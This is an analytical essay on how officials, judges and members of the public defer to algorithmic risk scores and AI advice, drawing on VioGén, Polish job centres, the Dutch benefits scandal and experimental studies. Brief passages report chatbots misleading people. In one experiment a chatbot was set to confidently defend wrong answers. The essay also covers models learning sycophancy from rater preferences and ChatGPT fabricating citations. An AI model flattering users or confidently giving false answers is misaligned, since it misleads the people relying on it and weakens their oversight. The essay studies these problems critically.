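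Officials also need time to work out whether a score is wrong in a particular case. An official with forty files to finish today can't investigate each one, and before investigating she knows only how often such scores are wrong in general. If that is one time in ten, she will follow nearly all of them, which may be a sensible use of her day. But the cases where the score misses something important look the same as the others until somebody reads them. Managers can make this worse by using the software as a reason to give each official more files, because the time it saves is then no longer available for checking its scores.

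A written justification lets a claimant see why an official departed from the usual treatment, and having to write one discourages officials from doing favours for people they like. But if an agency asks for reasons only when an official disagrees with the score, disagreeing takes more work than agreeing. The agency could ask for a sentence of reasons either way, or check a random sample of the cases in which officials agreed.

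### Defaults

Suppose the software fills in "refuse" before the official opens the file, and the refusal goes out at five o'clock unless she changes it. If it goes out, the agency's records don't show whether she read the file.

An office can leave many files unread without its override rate looking unusual. Suppose officials would disagree with one score in five if they read every file, but they read only one file in four. They will change 5% of the scores (0.2 × 0.25). Officials in a second office who read every file and disagree with one score in twenty will have the same override rate. If the agency then made the software more accurate, the rate would fall in both offices, but the first would still miss any errors in the three-quarters of files its officials don't read.

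A default also affects what officials have to justify. An official filling in an empty box asks what the decision should be, but when the box is already filled in, she asks whether the decision is wrong enough to change. That is a higher standard, so she may leave a refusal in place in a doubtful case that she would have approved from scratch. An agency can avoid this by having her record her own assessment before she sees the score. This takes more time, but it produces a record of how often her assessment and the score differ.

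Defaults are often harmless, and sometimes they protect people. If an agency renews a pension automatically unless an official finds a reason to stop it, the pensioner keeps receiving it even when nobody reads the file. So it matters which outcome the agency has chosen for unread cases.

### Targets and audits

An agency can check immediately whether an official agreed with the software, but it may need months to learn whether she was right, and sometimes it never does. This makes agreement tempting to measure. A manager might set a maximum override rate, or an auditor might compare each decision with the score and list the mismatches as errors.

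An official who handles 1,000 files might override 50 scores, correcting a mistake in 30 cases and introducing one in 20. Her overrides leave the agency with 10 fewer wrong decisions, but an auditor who treats the score as the right answer will report 50 errors. If she responds by no longer overriding scores, the auditor will report no errors even though she is making more wrong decisions than before.

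Auditors have reasons to examine departures from the score. An agency should want to know if one office overrides refusals mostly for claimants with local surnames. Similar people also have some claim to similar treatment, and a score can reduce differences between lenient and severe officials. But to serve these purposes, auditors have to read the files and ask whether each departure was justified. Research on front-line officials has long held that no set of instructions can cover every case, which is a large part of why agencies give these officials discretion. An auditor who counts every departure as an error treats the instructions as complete.

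Schmitz and Bryson would add that the people whose work a system supports must be able to check that it is working correctly. If an official can't do this and an auditor asks why she departed from the score, she can only say that it seemed wrong to her.

### Spain's VioGén

Under the current protocol from Spain's Ministerio del Interior, police officers formally make the final decision about a woman's risk level, whether or not they agree with the software, which does not learn from new cases or adjust its own cut-offs. An earlier manual, Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020* (2020), described the assessment as an aid to the professional's decision.

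But officers can only raise the level, not lower it. They are supposed to raise it based on signs that the form's indicators don't capture, such as the woman being too frightened to finish her sentences. An officer who thinks the formula gives too little weight to death threats has no clear ground for raising the level, because the form already covers threats.

Under these rules, an officer who thinks a score is too high has to leave it as it is, so the familiar 95% acceptance figure includes some cases in which the officer disagreed. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) at one point describes the figure as 95% of officers, but it is 95% of cases. Officers also exercise judgement before the system produces a score. In the version that Eticas audited, they have to decide whether each of 35 indicators is present, including matters of degree such as extreme jealousy. An officer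 who answers these questions carefully may have little reason to change the result.

Fear of blame is a poor explanation for the low override rate here. If it were the main influence, officers should raise levels often, because an unnecessary increase goes unnoticed, while an officer who leaves a low score unchanged may later have to explain a killing. The officer might be able to cite the score in their defense, but raising the level would still seem safer.

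The extra work that comes with a higher level explains more. The protocol sets compulsory protection measures for each level and a deadline for the next assessment, which is much shorter at higher levels.

| Risk level | Next assessment due within | Assessments needed in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Low, no court measures in force | 90 days | 1 |
| Medium | 30 days | 3 |
| High | 7 days | about 13 |
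| Extreme | 72 hours | 30 |

Police may close a low-risk case when no court measures are in force and the officer sees no conditions that would lead to another attack, whereas a medium-risk case normally stays open. If the officers handling a case cannot provide all the measures it requires, they must tell whoever controls the staff and equipment and record the problem in the system. Much of the extra work may fall on specialised colleagues rather than the officer who made the first assessment, but in a small unit that could be just as strong a reason to hesitate.

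Eticas reports that the designers set the cut-offs for an earlier version of the form partly to keep the distribution of cases proportional to the resources available for protection. With the October 2026 caseload, raising one low-risk case in ten to medium would increase the number of medium-risk cases by about 55%. Officers can therefore raise the risk level in individual cases, but they can't collectively do it often without a larger budget.

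The automatic level also works as a default. Officers should normally finish the assessment before the woman leaves the station, though they then have up to 72 hours to complete the final version. Eticas cites a 2020 study suggesting that officers relied more on the automatic result when the Covid-19 pandemic added to their workload. This is consistent with time pressure and defaults being a large part of why officers accept the score, though the audit gives no figures for the change.

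Officers may instead follow the score because they trust it. Juan José López-Ossorio, the psychologist who helped to build the system, told ABC News that officers with a lot of experience of the tool tend to trust it, and that it reduces the biases of professional judgement. He has an interest in saying so, but he could be right. According to ministry figures in The Star, about 14% of women rated at low risk later reported being harmed again. An officer who knew only that a woman was rated low risk would expect her not to report further harm, and would have no particular reason to raise her level. But that doesn't make the response adequate, because the 14% rate is above the 10% cut-off for police action in the earlier example.

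The ministry has rejected the audit, and its sources told elDiario.es that the work lacked academic rigour because it relied on 31 interviews, compared with more than five million assessments. That is a fair criticism of any general claim about women's experiences, but it doesn't affect the one-way rule, which the ministry wrote, or the 95% figure, which comes from a separate study. The ministry had also refused to give Eticas the data it needed for a larger analysis.

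VioGén is still in use in 2026, and growing. The local police in the city of Valencia joined it in March under an agreement published in the official gazette (BOE, 2026), and in September *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados* (Baena, 2026) reported 111,166 active and supervised cases. The ministry has been preparing a new risk protocol after analysing dozens of murders and attempted murders, according to *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (Borraz, 2026). The next government will have to introduce it, because the current one is only a caretaker. In November, *Interior se ve obligado a revelar los fallos del sistema* (Sánchez, 2026) reported that Spain's transparency council had given the ministry ten days to release the number of technical incidents in the old and new versions of VioGén.

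New risk factors could improve the scores without making officers any freer to depart from them. That freedom depends more on staffing. *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas* (Bolaños, 2026) cites a specialist prosecutor who calls VioGén 2 a good tool, but it reports that the units that assess victims are overloaded or don't yet exist. When the software flags a case as potentially lethal, the police report recommends further evaluation in court. If nobody is available to do that evaluation, the judge may have little to weigh against the police assessment.

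### Polish job centres

Clerks in Polish job centres formally had more freedom than Spanish police, since they could change an unemployed person's profile in either direction, but they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. Of the three profiles, the first was for people who were supposed to need little help. People in the second could get most of the standard programmes, while those in the third, whom the system treated as furthest from work, could get very few.

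The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group that studied the scheme, reported that clerks rarely intervened because they had little time to consider the details of a case, feared repercussions from their supervisors, and saw the result as objective. The lack of time matters because intervening takes extra work. The fear of repercussions combines blame with the treatment of departures as errors, and it concerns the clerks' superiors, whom the American survey experiments did not cover. Seeing the result as objective is closer to automation bias. The reports don't show how much each reason contributed.

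The override rate may understate how much clerks influenced the profiles. A clerk interviewed the unemployed person and entered the answers, so one who thought a man belonged in the second profile could ask a question again or record a borderline answer differently. The software would then produce the profile the clerk wanted, and the statistics would show no override. Nobody can tell from the override rate how often this happened. If it did, clerks had more authority in practice than the rate suggests, but neither the jobseeker nor an auditor could see them use it.

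Poland's Supreme Audit Office criticised the profiling of unemployed people as ineffective. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that a statute, rather than a ministerial regulation, had to set the scope of the data the government collected on them. The government abolished the profiling in 2019. The ruling did not address how much practical effect a clerk's right to change a profile had.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

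From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to score applications for childcare benefit, and officials looked more closely at those with the highest scores. An official could ask the parents for documents and could decide that nothing was wrong, so the score did not by itself establish fraud or require anyone to repay money.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the officials who did this work received no information about why an application had scored highly. This made the score hard to dispute. If an official knows that the software flagged a family because of an unusual number of childcare hours, she can ask about the hours and close the file when she gets a good answer. Without that explanation, she has to look for anything that might be wrong, and a missing signature or an unpaid contribution can seem to confirm the suspicion. She also can't check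 whether the system is working correctly, as Schmitz and Bryson would require, because she doesn't know what the score is based on.

The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model had used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as an indicator, and judged this discriminatory. An official who knew that might have discounted the score for a parent without Dutch nationality. But without seeing the reasons for a score, she could not tell which scores to discount.

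Financial targets added to the pressure on officials. After a highly publicised benefits fraud in 2013, politicians demanded tougher enforcement, and the government expected the extra enforcement to pay for itself. Amnesty International argued that this gave the tax authority an incentive to recover as much money as possible, whether or not the accusations were correct. An official who correctly cleared a family recovered no money, so by that measure her work on the file counted as a loss.

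No figure seems to have been published for how often officials departed from the model, and it isn't clear what would count as a departure. An official who opened a flagged file and found nothing wrong had not overridden the model, which only selected files. Comparing how often officials cleared flagged families and families chosen at random would be more revealing. If they cleared both groups equally often, either the model was useless or the officials were ignoring it. If they cleared flagged families less often, the model might have been finding real problems, or the officials might have been looking harder for faults because of the flag. To distinguish these two explanations, someone would have to give officials files without telling them which ones the model had selected.

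The risk model was only one part of the scandal. Many of the affected parents came under suspicion because officials were investigating their childcare agency, which did not require an individual score. When families were ruined, the cause was often the all-or-nothing rule that the tax authority applied next. Parents who could not prove that they had paid a small part of their costs had to repay the whole year's benefit, which could run to tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading of the law until October 2019. Until then, even a caseworker who thought a family honest might have believed that she had no lawful way to be lenient, regardless of how the file had been selected.

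Blame did little to restrain officials before the scandal became public. A parent who wrongly lost her benefit had to show that the authority was mistaken, often without access to the full file, and the mistake stayed invisible until she did. An internal legal adviser warned in 2017 that the authority had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act. A parliamentary committee exposed the wider pattern in *Ongekend onrecht*, its December 2020 report, and the government resigned the following month. The tax authority had stopped using the risk model earlier in 2020, but the state was still compensating parents five years later.

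## How often do people follow machine advice, including when it is wrong?

An official who fears blame or has no time may accept a score she doesn't believe. Researchers have also studied whether people believe machines too readily, mostly in experiments where the researchers control the advice. Results vary widely. In one set of experiments, people rejected an algorithm's advice about nine times in ten. In another, people who consulted a chatbot accepted its wrong answers about four times in five.

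### What would count as too much deference

As with VioGén's 95% acceptance rate, frequent agreement doesn't by itself prove deference. Suppose an official and a system each get 95% of yes-or-no cases right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 90.5%

of cases, even if the official never sees the system's output.

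Researchers can measure the effect of wrong advice by comparing people who received it with people who decided alone. If 30% of officials get a case wrong unaided and 50% get it wrong after bad advice, the advice has added 20 percentage points of error. To test whether people follow machines more readily than other people, researchers can give everyone identical advice, telling some that it came from a machine and others that it came from a person. If half of each group follows bad advice, people may be too willing to take advice in general, but they aren't especially willing to take it from machines.

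The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias sometimes leads people to act on a system's incorrect advice, and sometimes to overlook problems because the system failed to flag them. Most of these experiments test only the first mistake. An officer who stops worrying about a woman because the software rated her low risk is making something close to the second.

### Dutch school boards

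Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, compared machine advice with human advice. They asked Dutch participants to imagine sitting on a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. Each teacher had a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting how well she would perform. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, others read that consultants had, and all read that the scores were 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose which to believe.

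Very few participants followed the score. In the first experiment, with 605 members of the public, 11.5% dismissed the teacher with the lowest score when an algorithm had produced the scores, and 11.9% did when consultants had. In the second, with 904 people, the figures were 10.8% and 9.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. People choosing at random would have dismissed the lowest scorer a third of the time, so most participants were clearly going by the written evaluation.

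These results are good evidence against a general tendency to obey machines, but the conditions made it easy to resist. The contrary evidence was next to the score in a small table, and acting on it took no extra work. In a welfare office, such evidence might be on page 30 of a file or might never have been collected. The experiments also can't show that participants were right to reject the score. The three teachers were fictional, so nobody knows which would have turned out worst, and if the score really was 95% accurate, rejecting it nine times in ten could have been a mistake.

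The second experiment also tested selective adherence, people's tendency to follow advice mainly when it fits what they already believe. For some participants, the researchers gave the lowest-scoring teacher a Moroccan surname, because many Dutch people hold negative stereotypes about Moroccan-Dutch citizens. They then repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants in February 2021, just after the childcare benefits scandal brought down the government. The table shows the share of participants of Dutch descent who dismissed the low-scoring teacher.

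| Participants and source of the score | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|
| Public, algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Public, consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Among participants from the public, the teacher with a low score lost her job in 12.3% of cases if she had a Moroccan surname and 8.6% if she had a Dutch one, combining the results for algorithmic and human advice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that selective adherence affects both kinds of advice. But the difference is statistically significant at the usual level only in a one-sided test, which is more lenient, and nearly all of it comes from participants who thought consultants had produced the scores. The gap was one percentage point among those who thought an algorithm had. The experiment had too few participants to show that the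 two sources differ, but it provides little evidence that people follow algorithms selectively.

The civil servants did the opposite, dismissing the Moroccan-Dutch teacher less often. They also followed the algorithm less than they followed the consultants, by 4.8% to 8.6%. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them alert to discrimination and wary of algorithms. A third of the participants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of how public bodies use algorithms. Among the 498 who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap between the algorithm and the consultants was small enough to be chance. The civil servants may also have wanted to appear fair because they were answering a government-linked panel. We can't tell how much each explanation contributed, or whether the caution lasted, because no similar group was tested before the scandal.

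American research supports selective adherence somewhat more. In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score before deciding whether to hold a defendant until trial. As Alon-Barkat and Busuioc recount, the legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that judges were more likely to accept low scores for white defendants and to override similar scores for black defendants. The judges may have known things about the cases that the scores left out, so this doesn't prove prejudice. But Ben Green and Yiling Chen found a related pattern in experiments with members of the public, who followed an algorithm more when it predicted high risk for a black defendant or low risk for a white one.

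### Appreciation and aversion

Earlier laboratory researchers had identified two opposite tendencies. In 2019 Jennifer Logg and colleagues described "algorithm appreciation" after finding that people gave more weight to advice they thought came from an algorithm than to advice they thought came from a person. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues had described "algorithm aversion" after finding that people turn against an algorithm when they see it make mistakes, even if it outperforms humans overall, as Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recount in *Bias in the Loop*.

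Both can be true if people start out trusting an algorithm and lose confidence when they see it fail. If so, people would probably defer longest where failures are hardest to see, as when a judge needlessly detains someone.

Rejecting good advice can be just as dangerous as accepting bad advice. In 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

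### Cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 university-educated members of the public, aged 25 or under, from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, sometimes wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. With only two possible answers, anyone who switched to follow wrong advice must have been right the first time, so the experiment is good at isolating errors that advice causes.

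When participants could check the answer by looking carefully, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and skill at the task. Neither the cadets nor the public changed their answers significantly more often for advice they believed came from an AI than for advice they believed came from a human analyst. Testing mattered more to the cadets, who switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested as when they read that testing was still under way, which seems a sensible way to decide whom to trust.

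The paper suggests that military education helps to explain the cadets' results, but acknowledges that it can't prove this. One reason for doubt is that the cadets were much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, which is about chance. Someone who can barely tell the aircraft apart has a good reason to take advice. The statistical adjustment may not fully remove this difference, and the two groups also took part three years apart.

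Kahn and colleagues report that aversion was far more common than automation bias, and that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. But this figure seems to include people who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change, so it probably greatly overstates how often people rejected advice they needed.

### When correcting a mistake takes work

Beck and colleagues ran an experiment that was closer to office work, asking 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted errors in some. Half the participants only had to mark the figures they thought were wrong, while the other half also had to find and type in the right ones.

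Participants who had to supply the right figure marked fewer figures as wrong and missed more of the errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this as an example of how a preference for mental shortcuts leads to automation bias, and the result also fits the earlier argument that officials override less when overriding takes work. But these participants were slightly more accurate overall, at 68% compared with 66%, because they made fewer unnecessary changes to figures that were already right. A second analysis that adjusted for participants' characteristics found no difference in accuracy. The extra work seems to have discouraged unnecessary corrections about as much as necessary ones.

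A welfare agency that requires a written reason for every override might therefore lose less accuracy than expected. But a wrongful refusal may hurt a family much more than a needless payment hurts the agency.

Participants with more favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth made no clear difference, perhaps because it was only 75 pence. It also made no difference whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong. This doesn't necessarily count against algorithm aversion, because participants apparently had to spot the early errors themselves, and those who missed them had no reason to lose confidence.

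How often people caught an error depended heavily on its type. They caught 82% of figures with a mistaken digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong part of the table, but only 31% when they had to understand the rules about which emissions count. Some participants probably missed these errors because they didn't understand the rules, not because they trusted the AI, and would have made the same mistake alone. The experiment had no group working without suggestions, so we can't tell how many.

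### Chatbots

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, did include such a group. Their puzzles were designed to have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first of three experiments, 121 people attempted seven puzzles alone, while 238 could consult a chatbot. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and the researchers had secretly instructed it to give the correct answer to some puzzles and confidently defend the tempting wrong answer to others.

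| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, set to answer correctly | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, set to answer wrongly | 31.5% |

Participants consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time. This figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. People also chose when to consult it, and those who found the puzzles hard may have done so more often. The comparison with people working alone is more reliable, because the researchers assigned participants to the two groups at random. Access to a wrong chatbot raised the error rate by about 14 percentage points, from 54.2% among people working alone to 68.5%.

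Fourteen points is still a large effect, and a clear case of undue deference on the first comparison. But access to the chatbot also did a lot of good when it was right. If a is the share of puzzles that it answers correctly, people with access do better than people without it when

71.0a + 31.5(1 − a) > 45.8, which is the same as a > 36%

If people relied on a chatbot in the same way however accurate it was, one that was wrong more than half the time would still raise their scores, partly because they did so badly on their own. An experienced caseworker who gets most of her files right has more to lose from bad advice and less to gain from good advice, so she would need a much more accurate chatbot to benefit.

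Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny and treating it as one's own judgment. They distinguish this from using a calculator, where a person hands over one step but keeps control of the reasoning. Their experiment doesn't fully support the term, because it recorded only whether people gave the chatbot's answer. Those who did may not have thought at all, or they may have reasonably believed that chatbots are usually right about arithmetic. People also rejected wrong answers more often than right ones (20.2% versus 7.3%), so at least some of them were checking. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be sensible when the system is better than the person.

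More worryingly, people with access to the chatbot rated their confidence in their answers at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Their confidence didn't fall significantly when they received more wrong answers. An official in this position would have little reason to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. They did worse, but with or without the time limit, about three-quarters of those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers. In the third, wrong advice reduced people's accuracy even though the researchers paid them for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right.

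In the university's own summary, Wharton Executive Education (2026) says the findings have significant implications for managers. But solving trick puzzles for a researcher is very different from deciding a benefit claim. None of the three experiments compared the chatbot with a human adviser, so a confident stranger who explained why the ball costs 10 cents might have misled just as many people.

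### Judges and risk scores

Bail and sentencing give a better idea of how professionals respond to machine advice when their decisions matter. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on the scores that courts, mostly in the United States, use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime or fail to appear. They conclude that the scores have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions so far.

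The most rigorous study in the review is a field experiment covering 1,891 cases. Judges made some decisions with a score called the Public Safety Assessment and others without it. When they saw the score, they followed its recommendation 70% of the time. But they released people who went on to offend, and imposed needlessly harsh conditions on people who didn't, about as often as when they hadn't seen it. Much of the 70% may therefore be agreement that would have happened without the score. However, an experiment of this size could miss a small effect, and helpful and harmful deference could have cancelled each other out.

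Less rigorous studies show more change. A pooled analysis of 22 of them found that the odds of imprisonment were about 37% lower where courts used risk assessments. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, because courts that adopt a score often make other reforms at the same time. In Kentucky, more defendants were released before trial immediately after judges had to start considering scores, but the increase almost disappeared within a few years. If judges were gradually deferring more to the scores, the effect should have grown.

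It is harder to tell whether judges improve outcomes by overriding the algorithm, because researchers can't see what detained defendants would have done if released. One solution is to study courts that assign cases to judges at random. Strict and lenient judges there see similar defendants on average, so researchers can use the people whom lenient judges release to estimate what would have happened if strict judges had released more people.

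Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used this method in 2018 and found that judges often released high-risk defendants who faced minor charges, while treating low-risk defendants with serious charges as dangerous. In their simulations, an algorithm could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. This suggests that many departures from a good score would make decisions worse. But their algorithm was more sophisticated than the point systems most courts use. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues compared judges with one such system, the Public Safety Assessment, and found that it made more mistakes than the judges and that following it would have led to unnecessary cash bail.

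Victoria Angelova and colleagues found that some judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, these judges seemed to make better use of information the algorithm lacked. They were less likely to release defendants when there were aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The judges whose overrides made things worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether someone will cause trouble before trial. The study covered only 62 judges, so the explanation is tentative. But it suggests that the quality of overrides depends a lot on who makes them and what they know, so a court that wanted better decisions would have to do more than raise or lower the override rate.

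Overrides can also add unfairness. In Virginia, an algorithm identified convicted people who might not need to go to prison. Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac found that judges' departures from its advice favoured some defendants based on age, marital status or employment, and led to longer sentences for black defendants. They estimated that following the advice consistently would have meant less imprisonment and slightly more reoffending. Whether the overrides made things worse overall therefore depends partly on how one weighs a year in prison against the risk of another crime.

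### Why the results differ

The type of participant explains part of the disagreement. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) examined about 13 studies that tested for automation bias and reached conflicting results. Most of the studies that found it either gave paid online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a stranger would reoffend, or gave experts tasks unrelated to their jobs. Studies of experts doing their real work found much weaker evidence of over-reliance, or none.

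This is only a pattern across a few studies. Several of those that found automation bias also asked people to predict the future, which is harder than recognising something in front of them, so the type of task may explain part of the effect that Ziadeh and Knoche attribute to motivation. Non-experts also don't always defer to the advice. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, gave 48 non-experts parole decisions with AI advice that was right exactly half the time, so anyone who always copied it would have scored 50%. Participants scored 60.2% on their own and 59.4% with the advice, so as a group they can't have copied it much.

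People seem to resist bad advice best when they can check it. The school board participants had a contrary evaluation in front of them, and the people checking emissions figures caught most of the errors visible in the table. Checking the chatbot's puzzle answers meant solving the puzzles, which most people couldn't do reliably on their own. Many official predictions are even harder to check. An official can look up whether a claimant has declared her income, but he can't tell for certain from the file whether a man will attack his former partner next month.

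Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely on AI more when they see its recommendation before forming a view, and decide more accurately when they form a view first. Participants in the aircraft experiment had to commit to an answer first, whereas those with a chatbot could consult it before thinking about the puzzle. This may help explain why the cadets and the public seemed so much harder to mislead.

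The effects of stakes and accountability are harder to assess. Judges have to answer for their decisions, and the evidence suggests that they defer fairly little. Civil servants were cautious just after a scandal had shown the harm deference could do. But judges also have more experience and status than most officials, and more time than some, so these comparisons don't isolate accountability. The small bonus in the emissions experiment had no effect, and payment and feedback together did not stop the chatbot's errors from spreading. Motivating people to get the right answer seems to help only if they are also able to find it.

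Deference may also increase as systems improve. Kahn and colleagues cite a review finding that people made more automation errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A more accurate system can still reduce the total number of wrong decisions. If a system is wrong in 20% of cases and officials miss half of those errors, 10% of decisions end up wrong because of it. If a better system is wrong in only 2% of cases and officials miss nine errors in ten, the figure is 1.8%. However, officials are much less likely to notice when the better system gets a claimant's case wrong.

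These findings suggest that officials are most likely to defer when they see a prediction before forming a view and can't easily check it. A clerk in a Polish job centre was doing his real job, like the experts who showed little automation bias, but he worked in a hurry, as online workers paid by the task do. His experience would have helped him catch the software's mistakes only if he had been able to apply that experience.

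## Does relying on machines weaken the human power to decide over time?

Most experiments on machine advice last less than an hour, so they can't show what happens to an official who works with the same software for ten years. In that time, she could lose the legal right to decide if a legislature or ministry changes the rules. She could keep that right but lose effective authority if the software's output settles her cases regardless of her own judgment. She could also lose the skill to judge a case without the software.

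People can lose formal authority, effective authority or skill without losing the other two. A Spanish police officer who may raise a risk level but not lower it has less formal authority than a Polish clerk who could change a profile in either direction, though the officer may be just as good at judging cases. An experienced caseworker with forty files to finish today has the right and the skill to decide but little effective authority. A recruit who has only ever worked with the software might have full authority but not know how to use it.

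Each loss also needs its own evidence. Researchers can detect a loss of the legal right to decide by comparing successive versions of a law or protocol. To detect a loss of skill, they would need officials to judge cases without the software, both before the agency introduces it and some years later, and would then check both sets of judgements against what happened.

Effective authority is harder to measure. An agency could track over the years how often officials override the machine's scores, but that rate can fall either because fewer scores are wrong or because officials catch a smaller share of the wrong ones. Apart from overrides of correct scores, the override rate equals the share of scores that are wrong multiplied by the share of wrong scores that officials catch.

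| | First year | Later, with better software | Later, with less careful officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores that are wrong | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Wrong scores that officials catch | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Override rate | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Decisions left wrong | 5% | 2.5% | 7.5% |

In both later cases, officials override the scores half as often, but the agency makes 50% fewer mistakes in one case and 50% more in the other. The agency could distinguish the two by putting wrong scores on some test files every year and counting how many its officials catch. The tests would have to be repeated to show change over time, whereas VioGén's 95% acceptance rate comes from a single study in 2014.

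### The Chancellor Trap

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes how effective authority could drift away from the people in charge without any change in the law. Niu separates *auctoritas*, the right to decide, from *potestas*, the capacity to process information and govern. This is close to the distinction between formal and effective authority. Chinese emperors had the right to decide everything but could not read every report from a large empire, so the people who read, sorted and answered the reports for them gained power. Niu finds three patterns in how they gained it.

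The first comes from the Qin dynasty. According to the historian Sima Qian, the chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked his officials what it was. Some said it was a horse, some kept quiet and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later had those who said it was a deer prosecuted. The officials had learned that contradicting the chancellor could get them prosecuted, so the emperor could no longer expect them to tell him the truth.

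Niu's modern counterpart is a method of training language models in which human raters compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree with people, a fault researchers call sycophancy. A minister who asks such a model whether her plan will work may get reasons why it will.

The comparison with Zhao Gao is rather loose. He contradicted the emperor and frightened everyone else into agreeing with him, whereas a sycophantic model flatters the person in charge. A closer match would be an official who doesn't correct a bad score because her supervisor counts every override as an error. Niu does mention that officials who dissent today risk their reputations.

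In the Tang pattern, intermediaries control what reaches the ruler. After the An Lushan rebellion in the eighth century, the emperors wanted to send orders to regional commanders faster than the civil service could, so they used palace eunuchs as messengers. These eunuchs, the commissioners for privy affairs, came to decide which reports the emperor read first. They could influence his decisions without forging anything, for example by holding back a report of a famine until he had approved a military campaign.

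Many offices connect a language model to a search system that picks the documents the model reads before it answers. The search system turns the question and each document into lists of numbers, then keeps the few documents whose lists are most similar to the question's. Suppose a welfare office holds 300 documents about a claimant and the system keeps ten. A letter from her sister about a loan might rank eleventh because its wording differs from the question's. The official then reads an accurate summary of the ten documents and has no sign that the letter exists. Niu proposes that such systems record which documents they found but left out, and why, so that auditors can look for patterns in the omissions.

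Niu also cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, saying the risk model sent families into an enforcement process that caseworkers could not reverse in practice. Niu blames the model for too much of the harm, much of which came from the all-or-nothing repayment rule.

People who keep the formal power to decide can end up approving whatever is drafted for them, as happened in Ming China. The Hongwu emperor abolished the post of chief minister in 1380 to keep all power for himself, but then had too many documents to answer. Secretaries began attaching a slip of paper with a suggested reply to each one. Only the emperor could approve a reply or write a different one, in red ink, but according to the dynasty's official history, he approved whatever the secretaries proposed. Language models now write such drafts, and signing a draft takes an official less work than rejecting it.

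Niu's example is *Mata v. Avianca*, an American case from 2023 in which a lawyer filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Looking up each decision would have taken much more work than signing the brief. But the other side's lawyers looked for the decisions, and the court punished the lawyer who had cited them. A draft refusal letter gets no such check from an opponent unless the claimant appeals.

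The history supports Niu less firmly than it seems to. An emperor who approved every draft may have been letting his secretaries rule, or they may have learned to propose what he wanted. The approval rate would be the same in either case. In 1380 the emperor took authority back from an intermediary by abolishing the post, but the paperwork remained, and similar power built up again in the hands of his secretaries. An agency that scrapped its software without hiring anyone to do the work could expect something similar.

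### Fewer visible failures

Niu expects that as governments become better at handling problems internally, fewer failures will reach the public, whether or not fewer occur. To see whether this is plausible, Niu compared ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024 (80 country-years). Niu used the AI Incident Database, which collects publicly reported failures of AI systems, to measure whether any failure became public in a given country and year, and a United Nations index to measure how far each government had moved its services online the year before.

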